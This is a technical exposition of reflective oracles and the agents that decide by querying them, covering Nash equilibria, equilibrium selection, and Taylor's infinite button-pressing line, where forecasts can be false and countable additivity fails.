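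Only some reflective oracles are limit computable. There are countably many programs, so they can approximate only countably many oracles, but the copycats alone give uncountably many. Wyeth and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the freedom an oracle has in its answers about machines that never halt. Because of this freedom, for any probability distribution over infinite sequences, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. They leave open which distributions, beyond the ordinarily computable ones, programs can sample with every reflective oracle.

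Some reflective oracles may be considerably weaker than a halting oracle. *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* describes a related device that is given a program which returns true, returns false or never halts. The device must give the program's output if there is one and may guess true or false otherwise. No program can do this, but the post proves that it is strictly easier than deciding whether programs halt. A commenter there says that some reflective oracles are also "low", meaning that deciding whether programs with such an oracle halt is no harder than deciding whether ordinary programs halt. The commenter relies on the low basis theorem, a general result about infinite search trees, but does not work out the proof for reflective oracles.

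### Oracles for programs with a time limit

A computable version is possible if the oracle only has to be right about programs that finish quickly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online post, explains why a time limit on each program is not enough. Suppose a query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about any program that finishes within a time limit that grows with n. A program could simulate a long calculation for n steps and, if it had not finished, query the oracle about itself with an exponentially larger n. Writing the larger n takes little time, so every program in the chain meets its own limit. After a few calls, the limit is long enough for the whole calculation, so the oracle would have to be right about the output of every program that halts.

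The post fixes this by applying the starting program's limit to the whole chain. Every program that the starting program asks about, directly or through others, must keep its running time and query length within that limit. If a program breaks this rule, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries are short enough to matter, so the post concludes that a consistent set of answers exists, much as in a finite game.

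Such an oracle can still save a great deal of computation. A user can learn whether a problem has any solution by making one query about a program that guesses a solution at random and checks it. A long calculation that needs little memory can be split among many programs, each doing a few steps and passing the intermediate state to the next through an oracle call. The post describes its results as very preliminary, and a commenter objected that the existence proof was not rigorous but expected it to work.

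## How an agent chooses by asking the oracle

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions with a single query. The query is about a program that compares the two actions and already contains the other agents, so the agent does not have to work out what each of them will do and then calculate a response. Fallenstein and colleagues designed the agent this way and proved that it follows causal decision theory.

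### Comparing two actions with one query

The agent models its surroundings with a world program, W, which simulates them and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure which world it lives in, W first draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's probabilities, then simulates it. W also contains the agent's program, A, just as a simulation of a factory contains the software that controls its robots.

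To find the consequences of an action a, Fallenstein and colleagues replace A's output with a and leave the rest of W unchanged. They call the altered program W_A(a). In their example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, so W_A(0) returns "$20" and W_A(1) returns "$15". A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1.

If W contains other agents of the same kind, running both versions many times and averaging the results could start an endless chain of simulations. The construction instead uses a machine E, which runs each version once and then flips a biased coin, so that it returns 1 with probability

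(u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2.

The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving always gives a valid probability. The agent's whole program is one oracle call, A = O(E, 1/2). It takes whichever action the oracle returns and never runs E itself.

Let U₁ and U₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0. Over all the randomness in the two runs, E returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. If action 1 is better, this probability is above 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, it is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0. If the actions are equally good, it is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer either way, and both actions are optimal. Conversely, an oracle that always gives the agent a best action meets the reflection conditions for this query. So A maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the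 query (E, 1/2).

Suppose $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the prizes are swapped, the expected utilities are 0.975 for action 0 and 0.775 for action 1. E then returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the agent still chooses action 0.

The oracle's answer shows which action is better but not by how much. Even if action 1 is better by only a millionth, the oracle answers 1 every time, whereas an agent that estimated the difference by sampling would need about a trillion runs. With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the better of those with action 2, and so on, so choosing among ten actions takes nine calls.

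### Relying on a successor

The agent in the $20 example doesn't need an oracle, because no other agent affects what it receives. An oracle becomes useful when the outcome depends on another agent of the same kind.

Suppose agent 0 can take a sure payoff of 0.6 (action 0) or defer to a successor and receive whatever the successor earns (action 1). The successor plays Matching Pennies against an opponent. The successor earns 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ, in which case the opponent earns 1. All three agents choose by querying the oracle.

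Agent 0 needs to know how well the successor can expect to do. Let s be the probability that the successor plays heads and r the probability that the opponent does, and call heads action 1. The successor's expected utility is r for heads and 1 − r for tails, so its machine E returns 1 with probability (r − (1 − r) + 1)/2, which equals r. The same calculation for the opponent, who wants the choices to differ, gives 1 − s.

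The oracle's conditions now determine both probabilities. If r were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make the successor play heads every time, so s would be 1. The opponent's machine would then never return 1, so the oracle's answers would make the opponent play tails every time, and r would be 0. If r were below 1/2, the same steps would make r equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so r is 1/2. If s were anything other than 1/2, the opponent would have a strictly better side to choose and r would be 0 or 1, so s is also 1/2. The oracle's answers to the two agents are independent, so their choices match half the time.

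Relying on the successor is therefore worth 0.5 to agent 0. Agent 0's machine E returns 1 with probability (0.5 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.45, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the sure payoff of 0.6. If the sure payoff were 0.4, the probability would be 0.55 and the agent would rely on its successor. An agent that trusted its successor to win every time would turn down the 0.6 and receive 0.5 on average.

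Agent 0's machine E runs the successor's program and the opponent's program. Each program makes one oracle call and stops, so E always finishes.

### Predicting an action without treating it as evidence

The oracle also assigns a probability to the agent's own action, because A is a program like any other. The successor could query the oracle about itself before choosing and learn that it will play heads with probability 1/2.

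Philosophers disagree about whether a person could be in this position. Spohn and Levi argued that people cannot assign a probability to an action while they are deciding whether to do it. Alan Hájek objects that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of Spohn and Levi's view. They compare a deliberating person to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning, where the old time no longer counts and the new one has not appeared. They also think part of the dispute is about what to call a degree of belief.

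The reflective agent works whether or not agents can assign probabilities to their own actions. W_A(a) replaces A's output with a fixed action, so the agent needs no probability for its own action. If it did query the oracle about itself, it could ignore the answer and make the same choice. *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) argues more generally that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts.

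Other agents do respond to the probability of the agent's action, though. If the successor were more likely to play heads than tails, its opponent would play tails. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to self-ratification, a condition they take from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best consequences once the agent takes into account what choosing it reveals. Against an accurate predictor in Matching Pennies, tossing a fair coin is self-ratifying, but choosing heads is not, because it suggests that the opponent foresaw heads and will play tails.

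Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the probabilities of the outcomes given that the agent takes it, whether or not the action causes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

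The two theories disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player receives 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the cooperator receives 0. If the other player cooperates with probability c, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8c and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.2 + 0.8c. If cooperation is action 1, the machine E returns 1 with probability (−0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4, whatever c is. Every reflective oracle therefore makes both agents defect, and each receives 0.2.

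This happens even if the two agents run the same program. An evidential agent facing its twin would reason that if it cooperates, its twin almost certainly does too, so cooperating is worth about 0.8 and defecting about 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives causal decision theory's reply that cooperating is only a sign of a good outcome and does not help cause it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the evidential side. Its agents predict their own actions together with their observations, so deciding to cooperate makes them expect similar agents to cooperate. The paper argues that such similarities are real, for example among AI systems built from the same base model, and that an agent should use them.

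With an ordinary reflective oracle, however, an agent's action does not obviously provide any evidence. Separate oracle calls are independent, so an agent that knows the other player's probabilities learns nothing more from its own action about what that player will do. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, which describes a research meeting in May 2015, notes that causal and evidential calculations agree at a Nash equilibrium for this reason. They can differ for actions that have probability 0, because probabilities conditional on such actions are undefined.

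The participants got around this by giving mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε and mutual defection probability ε, then letting ε shrink to 0. For each positive ε, cooperation goes with the higher payoff, so they counted mutual cooperation as an "evidential equilibrium". But a commenter pointed out that their definition admits far too many outcomes, because a player can justify almost any action by assuming that each alternative would come with a bad enough response from the other player. Someone replied with a new definition, then conceded that it also seemed wrong.

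### Agents who play a Nash equilibrium

In Matching Pennies, the oracle's conditions led the successor and its opponent to the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players. They describe the case where each player has two actions, which extends to more actions through repeated comparisons.

A program F takes the actions of n agents and returns an outcome. To evaluate an action for agent i, the machine E_i fixes that action in F and runs the other agents' programs to get the other agents' actions. Agent i is the program A_i = O(E_i, 1/2), as before. By the theorem, the agents' probabilities of choosing action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries (E_i, 1/2).

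The proof uses only the earlier result about a single agent. At a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to what the others do. The reflection conditions on (E_i, 1/2) require exactly this of agent i, so they hold for all n agents exactly when the agents are at a Nash equilibrium.

With the right oracle, the agents can also reach any equilibrium of the game. If the game has a finite table of rational payoffs, we can fix the oracle's answers to the n queries at the probabilities of any chosen equilibrium. The machines E_i query the oracle only about each other, so those answers stay correct when the existence theorem fills in the rest. Many oracles produce the same equilibrium in a given game and differ in their answers about unrelated programs, so jessicata's description of the correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria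 as one-to-one is too strong.

### How the oracle selects an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the agents' reasoning does not determine which one they play. Suppose two agents each choose between an old technical standard (action 0) and a new one (action 1). Both receive 1 if they both choose the new standard, 0.5 if they both choose the old one, and 0 if they differ. If the other agent chooses the new standard with probability r, an agent's machine E returns 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75r. This exceeds 1/2 if r is above 1/3, which leaves three equilibria:

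| Probability that each agent chooses the new standard | Expected utility for each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

Each row corresponds to a possible oracle. If the oracle's answers lead both agents to the old standard, each correctly finds that switching alone would lower its payoff by 0.5. Both would prefer to switch together, but neither can make that happen by its own action. As with the copycat machine, more than one set of oracle answers is possible, and *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* traces the gaps between the copycat's possible answers to the same cause as the gaps between Nash equilibria.

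That post describes a different device, which draws its answers to all queries from a joint distribution. Each answer must be correct given that the device has produced it. Agents using it play a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the players. The two agents could both choose the new standard half the time and both choose the old one the other half, for an average of 0.75. Independent oracle calls cannot produce this pattern. But with the correlated device, both agents could also choose the old standard every time, so it does not guarantee a good outcome either.

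How the oracle answers a tied query can matter to other agents even when the agent making the query is indifferent. Suppose a successor gets 0.5 whatever it does, but its action 1 gives agent 0 a payoff of 1 and its action 0 gives agent 0 nothing. The successor's query is a tie, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability q, and neither agent's goals determine q. If agent 0 can instead take a sure 0.6, it relies on the successor when q is above 0.6 and takes the sure payoff when q is below 0.6.

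To narrow the oracle's choice, the *MIRIx Stanford report* suggests adding a little noise to every oracle call and keeping only the oracles that remain possible as the noise shrinks to zero. This corresponds to "trembling-hand" equilibrium in game theory, where players allow for occasional mistakes by others. Suppose two agents receive 1 if both choose action 1 and 0 otherwise. Both choosing action 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. With a little noise, the other agent sometimes chooses action 1, which makes action 1 strictly better and removes the bad equilibrium. But noise does not rule out the old standard, because a small chance that the other agent picks the new one is not enough to justify switching.

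A more direct approach is to select the oracle by how well the agents do. *cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing something like a Pareto optimum, a reflective oracle that no other could improve on for some agents without making others worse off. A plain Pareto optimum doesn't narrow the choice, because every program with a utility function has a counterpart with the opposite one, so any change that helps one agent hurts another. The proposal therefore considers only the agents that a computation depends on, directly or through other programs. It would favour the new standard over the old one.

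The same post considers Prisoner's Dilemma players who each match the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the proposed oracle would pick 1. It could not produce cooperation between agents who follow causal decision theory, because their machine E returns 1 with probability 0.4 under every reflective oracle, so mutual defection is the only outcome.

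### Finitely many players and programs that halt

Both theorems assume that the world programs halt with probability 1, whichever action the agent takes, and return an outcome that has a utility. Without this assumption, the agent can make an obviously bad choice. Suppose action 0 gives a sure payoff of 1, while action 1 starts a simulation that never ends. The machine E must run both versions of the world before it flips its coin, so it never returns a value. The oracle may then answer 1, in which case the agent takes action 1 and gives up the sure payoff.

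The result about Nash equilibria also assumes that there are finitely many players and that each player's machine contains the actual rules of the game and the other players' actual programs. A line of ten agents who want the button pressed meets these conditions. If pressing is action 1, the last agent's machine E returns 1 with probability (1 − 0 + 1)/2 = 1, so the last agent presses under every reflective oracle. The other nine get utility 1 whether they press or wait, so their queries are ties and the oracle determines which of them press.

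An endless line has infinitely many players, and its world program may not halt. If nobody presses, a search for the first press runs forever and never returns the utility of 0.

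## The endless line of agents, worked through

In Taylor's 2015 version of the button line, each agent consults the oracle about a short program that represents all later agents, and that program also gets its output from the oracle. No program searches for a press, so every program halts even if nobody ever presses the button.

### Two machines for each agent

Taylor gives agent i two machines. A_i makes the agent's choice, returning 1 to press and 0 to wait. B_i represents the event "agent i or a later agent presses". Both definitions refer to the next agent's B:

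- A_i = 1 − O(B_(i+1), 1)
- B_i = protect(A_i or B_(i+1))

A_i calls the oracle once to check whether B_(i+1) returns 1 with probability greater than 1, and returns the opposite of the answer. No probability exceeds 1, so the oracle never has to answer 1. It must answer 0 if the probability is below 1, but if the probability is exactly 1, the query is a tie and the oracle may give either answer. Agent i must therefore press if B_(i+1) has any chance of returning 0, and may press or not if B_(i+1) is certain to return 1.

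The expression "A_i or B_(i+1)" stands for a machine, Q_i, that runs both A_i and B_(i+1) and returns 1 if at least one of them does. B_i is a protected query about Q_i, because if B_i ran Q_i directly, B_0 would run B_1, which would run B_2, and so on without end.

A_i halts after one call, B_i halts as every protected query does, and Q_i halts because it only runs one of each. The reflection conditions for halting machines therefore cover the whole construction, and the oracle has no missing probability to assign. The machines differ only in the number i, so a single program that takes i as input works for the entire line.

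In Taylor's post the threshold in A_i appears as 0, but the accompanying text and proof require 1 under the convention that Fallenstein and colleagues use. The comparison machine E from the previous section confirms this. Let b_(i+1) be the probability that B_(i+1) returns 1. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth b_(i+1) according to the forecast, so with pressing as action 1, agent i's machine E returns 1 with probability

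(1 − b_(i+1) + 1) / 2 = 1 − b_(i+1)/2.

E is above 1/2 if b_(i+1) is below 1, and exactly 1/2 if b_(i+1) equals 1. An agent with a forecast of 0.9 has E = 0.55 and must press. With a threshold of 0, the same agent would have to wait, giving up a guaranteed 1 for an expected 0.9.

### Why every forecast equals 1

Let a_i be the probability that A_i returns 1, meaning that agent i presses. Let the forecast b_i be the probability that B_i returns 1. The definitions of the two machines give one rule for b_i and one for a_i.

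The forecast rule comes from Q_i, which returns 0 only if A_i and B_(i+1) both return 0. They make separate oracle calls, so their outputs are independent, and the probability that both return 0 is (1 − a_i)(1 − b_(i+1)). The protected query B_i has the same distribution as Q_i, so

b_i = 1 − (1 − a_i)(1 − b_(i+1)) = a_i + (1 − a_i)b_(i+1).

Agent i either presses or waits, and if it waits, the forecast for its successors applies. If agent i presses with probability 0.2 and that forecast is 0.5, then b_i is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

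A_i gives the pressing rule that a_i = 1 whenever b_(i+1) is below 1. The numbers in the last example break this rule, because a forecast of 0.5 for its successors would require agent i to press with certainty.

Taylor proves by contradiction that every forecast equals 1. Suppose some b_i is below 1. By the forecast rule, b_i is at least as large as b_(i+1), because adding agent i cannot make a press less likely. So b_(i+1) is also below 1. Under the pressing rule, agent i then presses with certainty, so the forecast rule gives b_i = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

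Once every forecast equals 1, the forecast rule becomes 1 = a_i + (1 − a_i), which is true for any a_i, and the pressing rule never applies. Each a_i can therefore be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, so they can all be 0. Taylor concluded that agents who reason this way may never press the button.

In a line of ten agents, the forecasts are also 1, but they are true because the last agent must press and the forecast rule passes the 1 back to the earlier agents. In the endless line, the forecasts are 1 even though no particular agent has to press.

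### From consistent numbers to a complete oracle

A reflective oracle has to answer correctly about every machine, and the button machines are only a few of them. Taylor's post states that the probabilities determine a suitable oracle but does not give the steps. The extension theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, which fills in the rest of an oracle around answers fixed in advance, supplies what is missing. For the case where nobody presses, the construction goes as follows:

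1. For every i, fix the oracle's answer about B_(i+1) at threshold 1 to be 1 every time. Each A_i then returns 0, so every agent waits.
2. For every i, fix the answer about Q_i to be 1 at every threshold below 1. B_i outputs one of these answers when its coin lands heads, so it returns 1 with probability 1.
3. Check the fixed answers. Q_i runs B_(i+1), which returns 1, so Q_i also returns 1 and the answers about it are correct. The query about B_(i+1) at threshold 1 is a tie, so the oracle may always answer 1.
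4. Apply the theorem to all remaining queries. The button machines query the oracle only about each other, and only at the thresholds already fixed, so the fixed answers stay correct.

The resulting oracle meets the reflection conditions everywhere. At a threshold of 0.001, it answers 0 about every A_i, since no agent presses. At a threshold of 0.999, it answers 1 about B_0, which does return 1. Both answers are correct about the machines. The error is taking B_0's output to mean that somebody presses, and the next section traces the source of that error.

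The same construction works for any other list of press probabilities a_i. In step 1, the oracle answers 1 with probability 1 − a_i instead of always, so agent i presses with probability a_i.

### Comparing the forecasts with what happens

Let t_i be the true probability that agent i or a later agent presses. The agents' oracle calls are independent, so the probability that agent i and all later agents wait is the product of (1 − a_j) over all j ≥ i, and t_i is 1 minus this product. Agent i's actual expected utility is t_i, regardless of the oracle's forecast.

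Taylor's post stops at the case where nobody presses. The other cases below, the test for true forecasts, and the comparison with equilibria are not in the post, but they follow from the same two rules.

| Press probabilities | Forecast b_0 | True probability t_0 | True probability t_10 | Sum of all a_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_i = 0 for every agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a_5 = 1, all others 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
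| a_i = 1/2^(i+1), so 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1 | about 0.711 | about 0.001 | 1 |
| a_i = 1/(i+2)², so 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 1 | 0.5 | about 0.083 | about 0.645 |
| a_i = 1/(i+2), so 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| a_i = 1/2 for every agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

When only agent 5 presses, agents 0 to 5 receive the utility they expected. Agent 5 had no reason to press, since its forecast for its successors was 1, but the tie allowed it. Agent 6 has the same forecast, but no later agent presses. So t_0 = 1 does not guarantee that the later forecasts are true.

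When the press probabilities halve each time, the failure is partial. The probability that everybody waits is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ..., which approaches about 0.289, so agent 0 has a 71.1% chance of getting what it wants. The true probabilities for agents 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.422, 0.230 and 0.120, but each has a forecast of 1.

Small differences in how fast the press probabilities shrink can matter a great deal. If a_i = 1/(i+2), the probability that the first n agents all wait is

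1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

The chance that all the agents wait falls to 0.001 after 999 agents and approaches 0, so somebody is certain to press, although the average wait is infinite. If each agent's probability of pressing is squared, the chance that the first n agents all wait becomes (n+2)/(2n+2). This approaches 1/2 rather than 0, so half the time nobody ever presses.

### When all the forecasts are true

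The last column of the table distinguishes the cases. Every forecast is true exactly when the press probabilities add up to infinity. Since each b_i is 1, proving this means showing that every t_i is 1 if the sum is infinite and some t_i is below 1 if it is finite.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any number x from 0 to 1, 1 − x is at most e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these bounds together shows that the probability that agents i to n all wait is at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of their press probabilities. Leaving out the agents before i removes only a finite amount from an infinite sum, so s grows without limit as n increases. The probability that they all wait therefore shrinks to 0, and t_i is 1. This holds for every i, so every forecast is true.

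Now suppose that the sum is finite. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so t_i is at most the sum of the press probabilities from agent i on. Since the whole sum is finite, this remaining sum becomes as small as we like for large enough i. It eventually drops below 1, and from then on every forecast is false.

The two halves of the proof together are a case of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result about infinite sequences of events. In the second half, where the sum is finite, t_i approaches 0, so agents far along the line have a forecast of 1 for something that almost certainly won't happen. The true probabilities therefore either are all 1 or tend to 0.

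### The equilibria of the true game

Suppose the agents knew each other's actual press probabilities instead of relying on the oracle's forecast. Agent i would then value waiting at t_(i+1) instead of b_(i+1), while pressing would still be worth 1. The press probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if a_i = 1 whenever t_(i+1) is below 1. If t_(i+1) equals 1, agent i is indifferent, so any value of a_i is allowed.

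The equilibria are exactly the lists of press probabilities with an infinite sum. If the sum is infinite, every t_i is 1 and every agent is indifferent, so no agent can gain by changing its choice. For the converse, suppose an equilibrium had some t_i below 1. Then t_(i+1), which is no larger, would also be below 1, so agent i would press with certainty. That would make t_i equal to 1, a contradiction. So every t_i is 1 in an equilibrium, and by the result above the sum is infinite.

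This is Taylor's proof with t in place of b. It rules out the case where every agent waits here because the press probabilities determine each t_i, whereas forecasts of 1 are compatible with any press probabilities.

By the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, equilibria and reflective answers are equivalent in finite games, but only one direction carries over to Taylor's line. Every equilibrium of the button game comes from some reflective oracle, because the construction above works for any list of press probabilities. However, a reflective oracle can also produce lists with a finite sum, which are not equilibria. In the finite theorem, each agent has a machine that runs the other agents' actual programs, whereas an agent in Taylor's line has only B_(i+1).

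The failures are also not close to being equilibria. Game theorists call a set of strategies an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. An agent in the button line can always get 1 by pressing, so the most it can gain is 1 − t_i. If the sum of the press probabilities is finite, this gain approaches 1 for agents far along the line. Any ε-equilibrium with a single ε below 1 for all agents must therefore have an infinite sum, which makes it an exact equilibrium.

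### Other games with infinitely many players

The infinite line itself might seem to cause the failure, since infinite games can behave in ways that finite ones cannot. Voorneveld's *The possibility of impossible stairways* shows that players who share the same payoff can end up with the lowest possible payoff even though each plays a dominant strategy, one that is optimal whatever the others do. For example, suppose everybody receives 1 if infinitely many players choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. No single player's choice affects the payoff, so action 0 is always optimal, but if everyone chooses it, they all receive 0.

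The button game does not have this defect. An agent can guarantee itself utility 1 by pressing the button, so it is not an equilibrium for every agent to wait, and every agent gets utility 1 in every equilibrium.

Some infinite games have no equilibrium. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of Voorneveld's in which infinitely many players each choose 0 or 1 and want to be in the minority. Action 0 wins if the long-run share of players choosing 1 exceeds one half, and action 1 wins otherwise. Tossing coins gives an equilibrium in Matching Pennies, but it does not help here. When the players choose independently, a theorem of Kolmogorov's implies that the share exceeds one half with probability 0 or 1. If the probability is 0, every player does best to choose 1, but then the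 share is 1. If the probability is 1, every player does best to choose 0, but then the share is 0.

A game by Peleg is closer to the button line because it depends on whether a sum is finite. The players again choose 0 or 1. As *symmetry equilibria and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* explains, each player's only best response is 1 if the sum of all the choices is certain to be finite, and 0 if it is certain to be infinite. But the sum is infinite if everybody chooses 1 and finite if everybody chooses 0, so the game has no equilibrium. It also has no ε-equilibrium for small enough ε.

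The button game avoids this contradiction because its agents are indifferent between pressing and waiting when enough others press. A small penalty for pressing would remove that indifference and leave the game with no equilibrium. Suppose an agent that presses receives 0.9 instead of 1, while an agent that waits still receives 1 if a later agent presses. If the press probabilities had an infinite sum, waiting would be worth 1 to every agent, so nobody would press and the sum would be 0. If the sum were finite, waiting would be worth almost nothing to agents far along the line, so they would all press and the sum would be infinite.

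A reflective oracle still exists for these agents, since the existence theorem covers every set of programs. Each agent now presses if the forecast for its successors is below 0.9, waits if it is above 0.9, and may do either if it is exactly 0.9. No forecast can be below 0.9, by the same argument as before. If one were, the forecast starting from the next agent would also be below 0.9, so the agent would press and its own forecast would be 1. An agent can therefore press only if the forecast for its successors is exactly 0.9. But if it has any chance of pressing, the forecast that includes it is above 0.9, and so is every earlier forecast, so all earlier agents wait. Under every reflective oracle, at most one agent in the line therefore has any chance of pressing, and every agent after it receives 0.

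## Why the oracle's conditions do not rule out the false forecast

Even when no agent in the endless line presses, the oracle's answers are correct about each machine. B_0 returns 1 because B_1 does, B_1 returns 1 because B_2 does, and so on, but no agent's action ever produces the 1. B_0 does not represent the event "somebody presses", because it never checks the whole line for a press.

### A recursion without a base case

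A recursive definition normally has a base case, where the chain of references stops at a known value. In a line of ten agents, the base case is the forecast of 0 after the last agent, but the endless line has none. If all the press probabilities are 0, the forecast rule b_i = a_i + (1 − a_i)b_(i+1) reduces to b_i = b_(i+1), so the forecasts must all be equal but can take any value from 0 to 1. An agent with a forecast below 1 would have to press, so the pressing rule leaves only a forecast of 1, even though the true value is 0.

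The same freedom exists for other press probabilities. Applying the forecast rule n times gives

1 − b_i = (probability that the next n agents, starting with i, all wait) × (1 − b_(i+n)).

The forecasts never increase along the line, so they approach some limit L. As n grows, the equation becomes

b_i = t_i + (1 − t_i)L.

A forecast is therefore the true probability of a press plus a share L of the probability that nobody ever presses. Setting L = 0 gives the true probabilities, which are the least solution. Taylor's agents always have L = 1. When the press probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the true probability for agent 0 is about 0.711, but 0.856 (with L = 1/2) and 1 (with L = 1) also satisfy the forecast rule alone. If the press probabilities add up to infinity, every true probability is 1 and L makes no difference, so the recursion has only one solution.

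No solution lies below the true probabilities, so a wrong forecast is always too high. It can lead an agent to wait when it should press, but never to press when it should wait.

Setting every forecast to 0 and applying the forecast rule repeatedly leads to the least solution. After one round, the forecast for agent i is a_i. After n rounds, it is the probability that at least one of the next n agents presses, which rises towards t_i as n grows. If every forecast starts at 1 instead, it stays at 1. Both results satisfy the reflection conditions, which require only that another round leave the forecasts unchanged.

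The existence proof requires conditions that hold in the limit whenever they hold along a sequence of oracles, and a condition selecting the least solution would not have this property. Suppose each agent presses with probability 0.1. Somebody is then certain to press, so the forecasts of 1 are true. They stay true for any positive press probability, though the first press comes later on average as the probability shrinks. Each case comes from some reflective oracle, and because the space of oracles is compact, a sequence of these oracles with press probabilities shrinking to 0 converges to another reflective oracle. In that limit every press probability is 0 and every forecast is still 1. So any conditions that admit all the oracles with true forecasts, and that are preserved in the limit, also admit the oracle with the false forecast.

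### Infinitely many zeros and a forecast of 1

The false forecast violates countable additivity. Somebody presses exactly when some agent is the first to press, and no two agents can both be first. The probability that somebody presses, t_0, is therefore the sum over all agents of the probability that each is the first to press. If every agent waits, each term is 0 and so is the sum, yet the forecast is 1.

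The forecasts do obey the weaker rule of finite additivity, which covers only finitely many events at a time. The forecast for the whole line equals the forecast probability that the first press comes from one of the first thousand agents, plus the forecast probability that it comes from a later one. If every agent waits, the sum is a thousand zeros for those agents plus 1 for the later ones. The same holds for the first million agents, or any other finite number, so checking finitely many agents never reveals an error.

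Bruno de Finetti's lottery has the same structure. It has a ticket for each natural number, every ticket has the same chance, and one is certain to win. *Beyond finite additivity* explains that each ticket would need probability 0, which countable additivity forbids because the probabilities would then sum to 0 instead of 1. Easwaran notes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that all theorists accept finite additivity, while countable additivity is controversial and often defended by the mathematics it makes possible. *Beyond finite additivity* argues that the lottery leads to a real inconsistency, but that a rule much weaker than countable additivity would also prevent it.

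The agents' payoffs don't depend on how the dispute over countable additivity ends. Somebody who rejected countable additivity could believe without contradiction that each agent will wait and that somebody will press. But when the oracle always answers 1 about the later agents, each agent definitely waits, so nobody presses and everyone receives 0, whatever anyone believed.

Countable additivity does not always prevent a forecast of this kind. A probability distribution can be defined over complete theories of arithmetic, each of which settles every sentence in its language. Such a theory can contain "some agent presses" together with "agent 0 waits", "agent 1 waits" and so on for every ordinary number, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and any finite number of them are compatible. The theory then describes "nonstandard" numbers, which are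 larger than every ordinary number, and the press happens at one of them. A distribution concentrated on theories like this can be countably additive and still give probability 1 to a press that no actual agent makes.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that distributions able to describe themselves cannot avoid nonstandard theories. The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "the probability of G is below 1". G has probability 1 under any distribution that meets the post's coherence and reflection requirements. By the reflection requirement, a theory drawn from such a distribution almost surely contains "the probability of G is above 0.9", and likewise for 0.99, 0.999 and so on. By countable additivity, the theory almost surely contains all these sentences at once, along with G. In such a theory, the probability of G falls short of 1 by an amount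 smaller than every positive ordinary fraction. The distribution therefore gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories.

The ω-rule would exclude the nonstandard press. This rule of inference permits the conclusion "every agent waits" from the infinitely many premises "agent 0 waits", "agent 1 waits" and so on. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) uses it to obtain a complete set of axioms for a language whose sentences can refer to their own probabilities. The paper's fixed-point construction gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, much as the recursion for a line of waiting agents permits any value from 0 to 1. The reflection conditions contain no counterpart to the ω-rule. Each concerns one machine and one threshold, and none requires a forecast about the whole line to agree with the answers about all the individual agents.

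### A machine that searches for a press

To test whether the problem is that B_i never searches for a press, we can replace it with a machine that does. Let S_i run the programs of agent i, agent i+1 and so on in order, returning 1 as soon as one of them presses. If none of them presses, S_i runs forever, so it never returns 0. Each agent i follows the same rule as before, pressing only if the oracle answers 0, but the rule now applies to S_(i+1) instead of B_(i+1).

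S_i never returns 0, so under the later convention for machines that may not halt, the oracle may answer as though S_i returned 1 with any probability q from t_i to 1. The formula with L gives the same range. If the oracle sets q = 1 for every search, it may answer 1 to every agent's query, and all the agents wait. Every search then runs forever, so t_i = 0 and q = 1 is a permitted value. The oracle's conditions therefore still allow the false forecast, even though S_i has exactly the meaning that B_i lacked.

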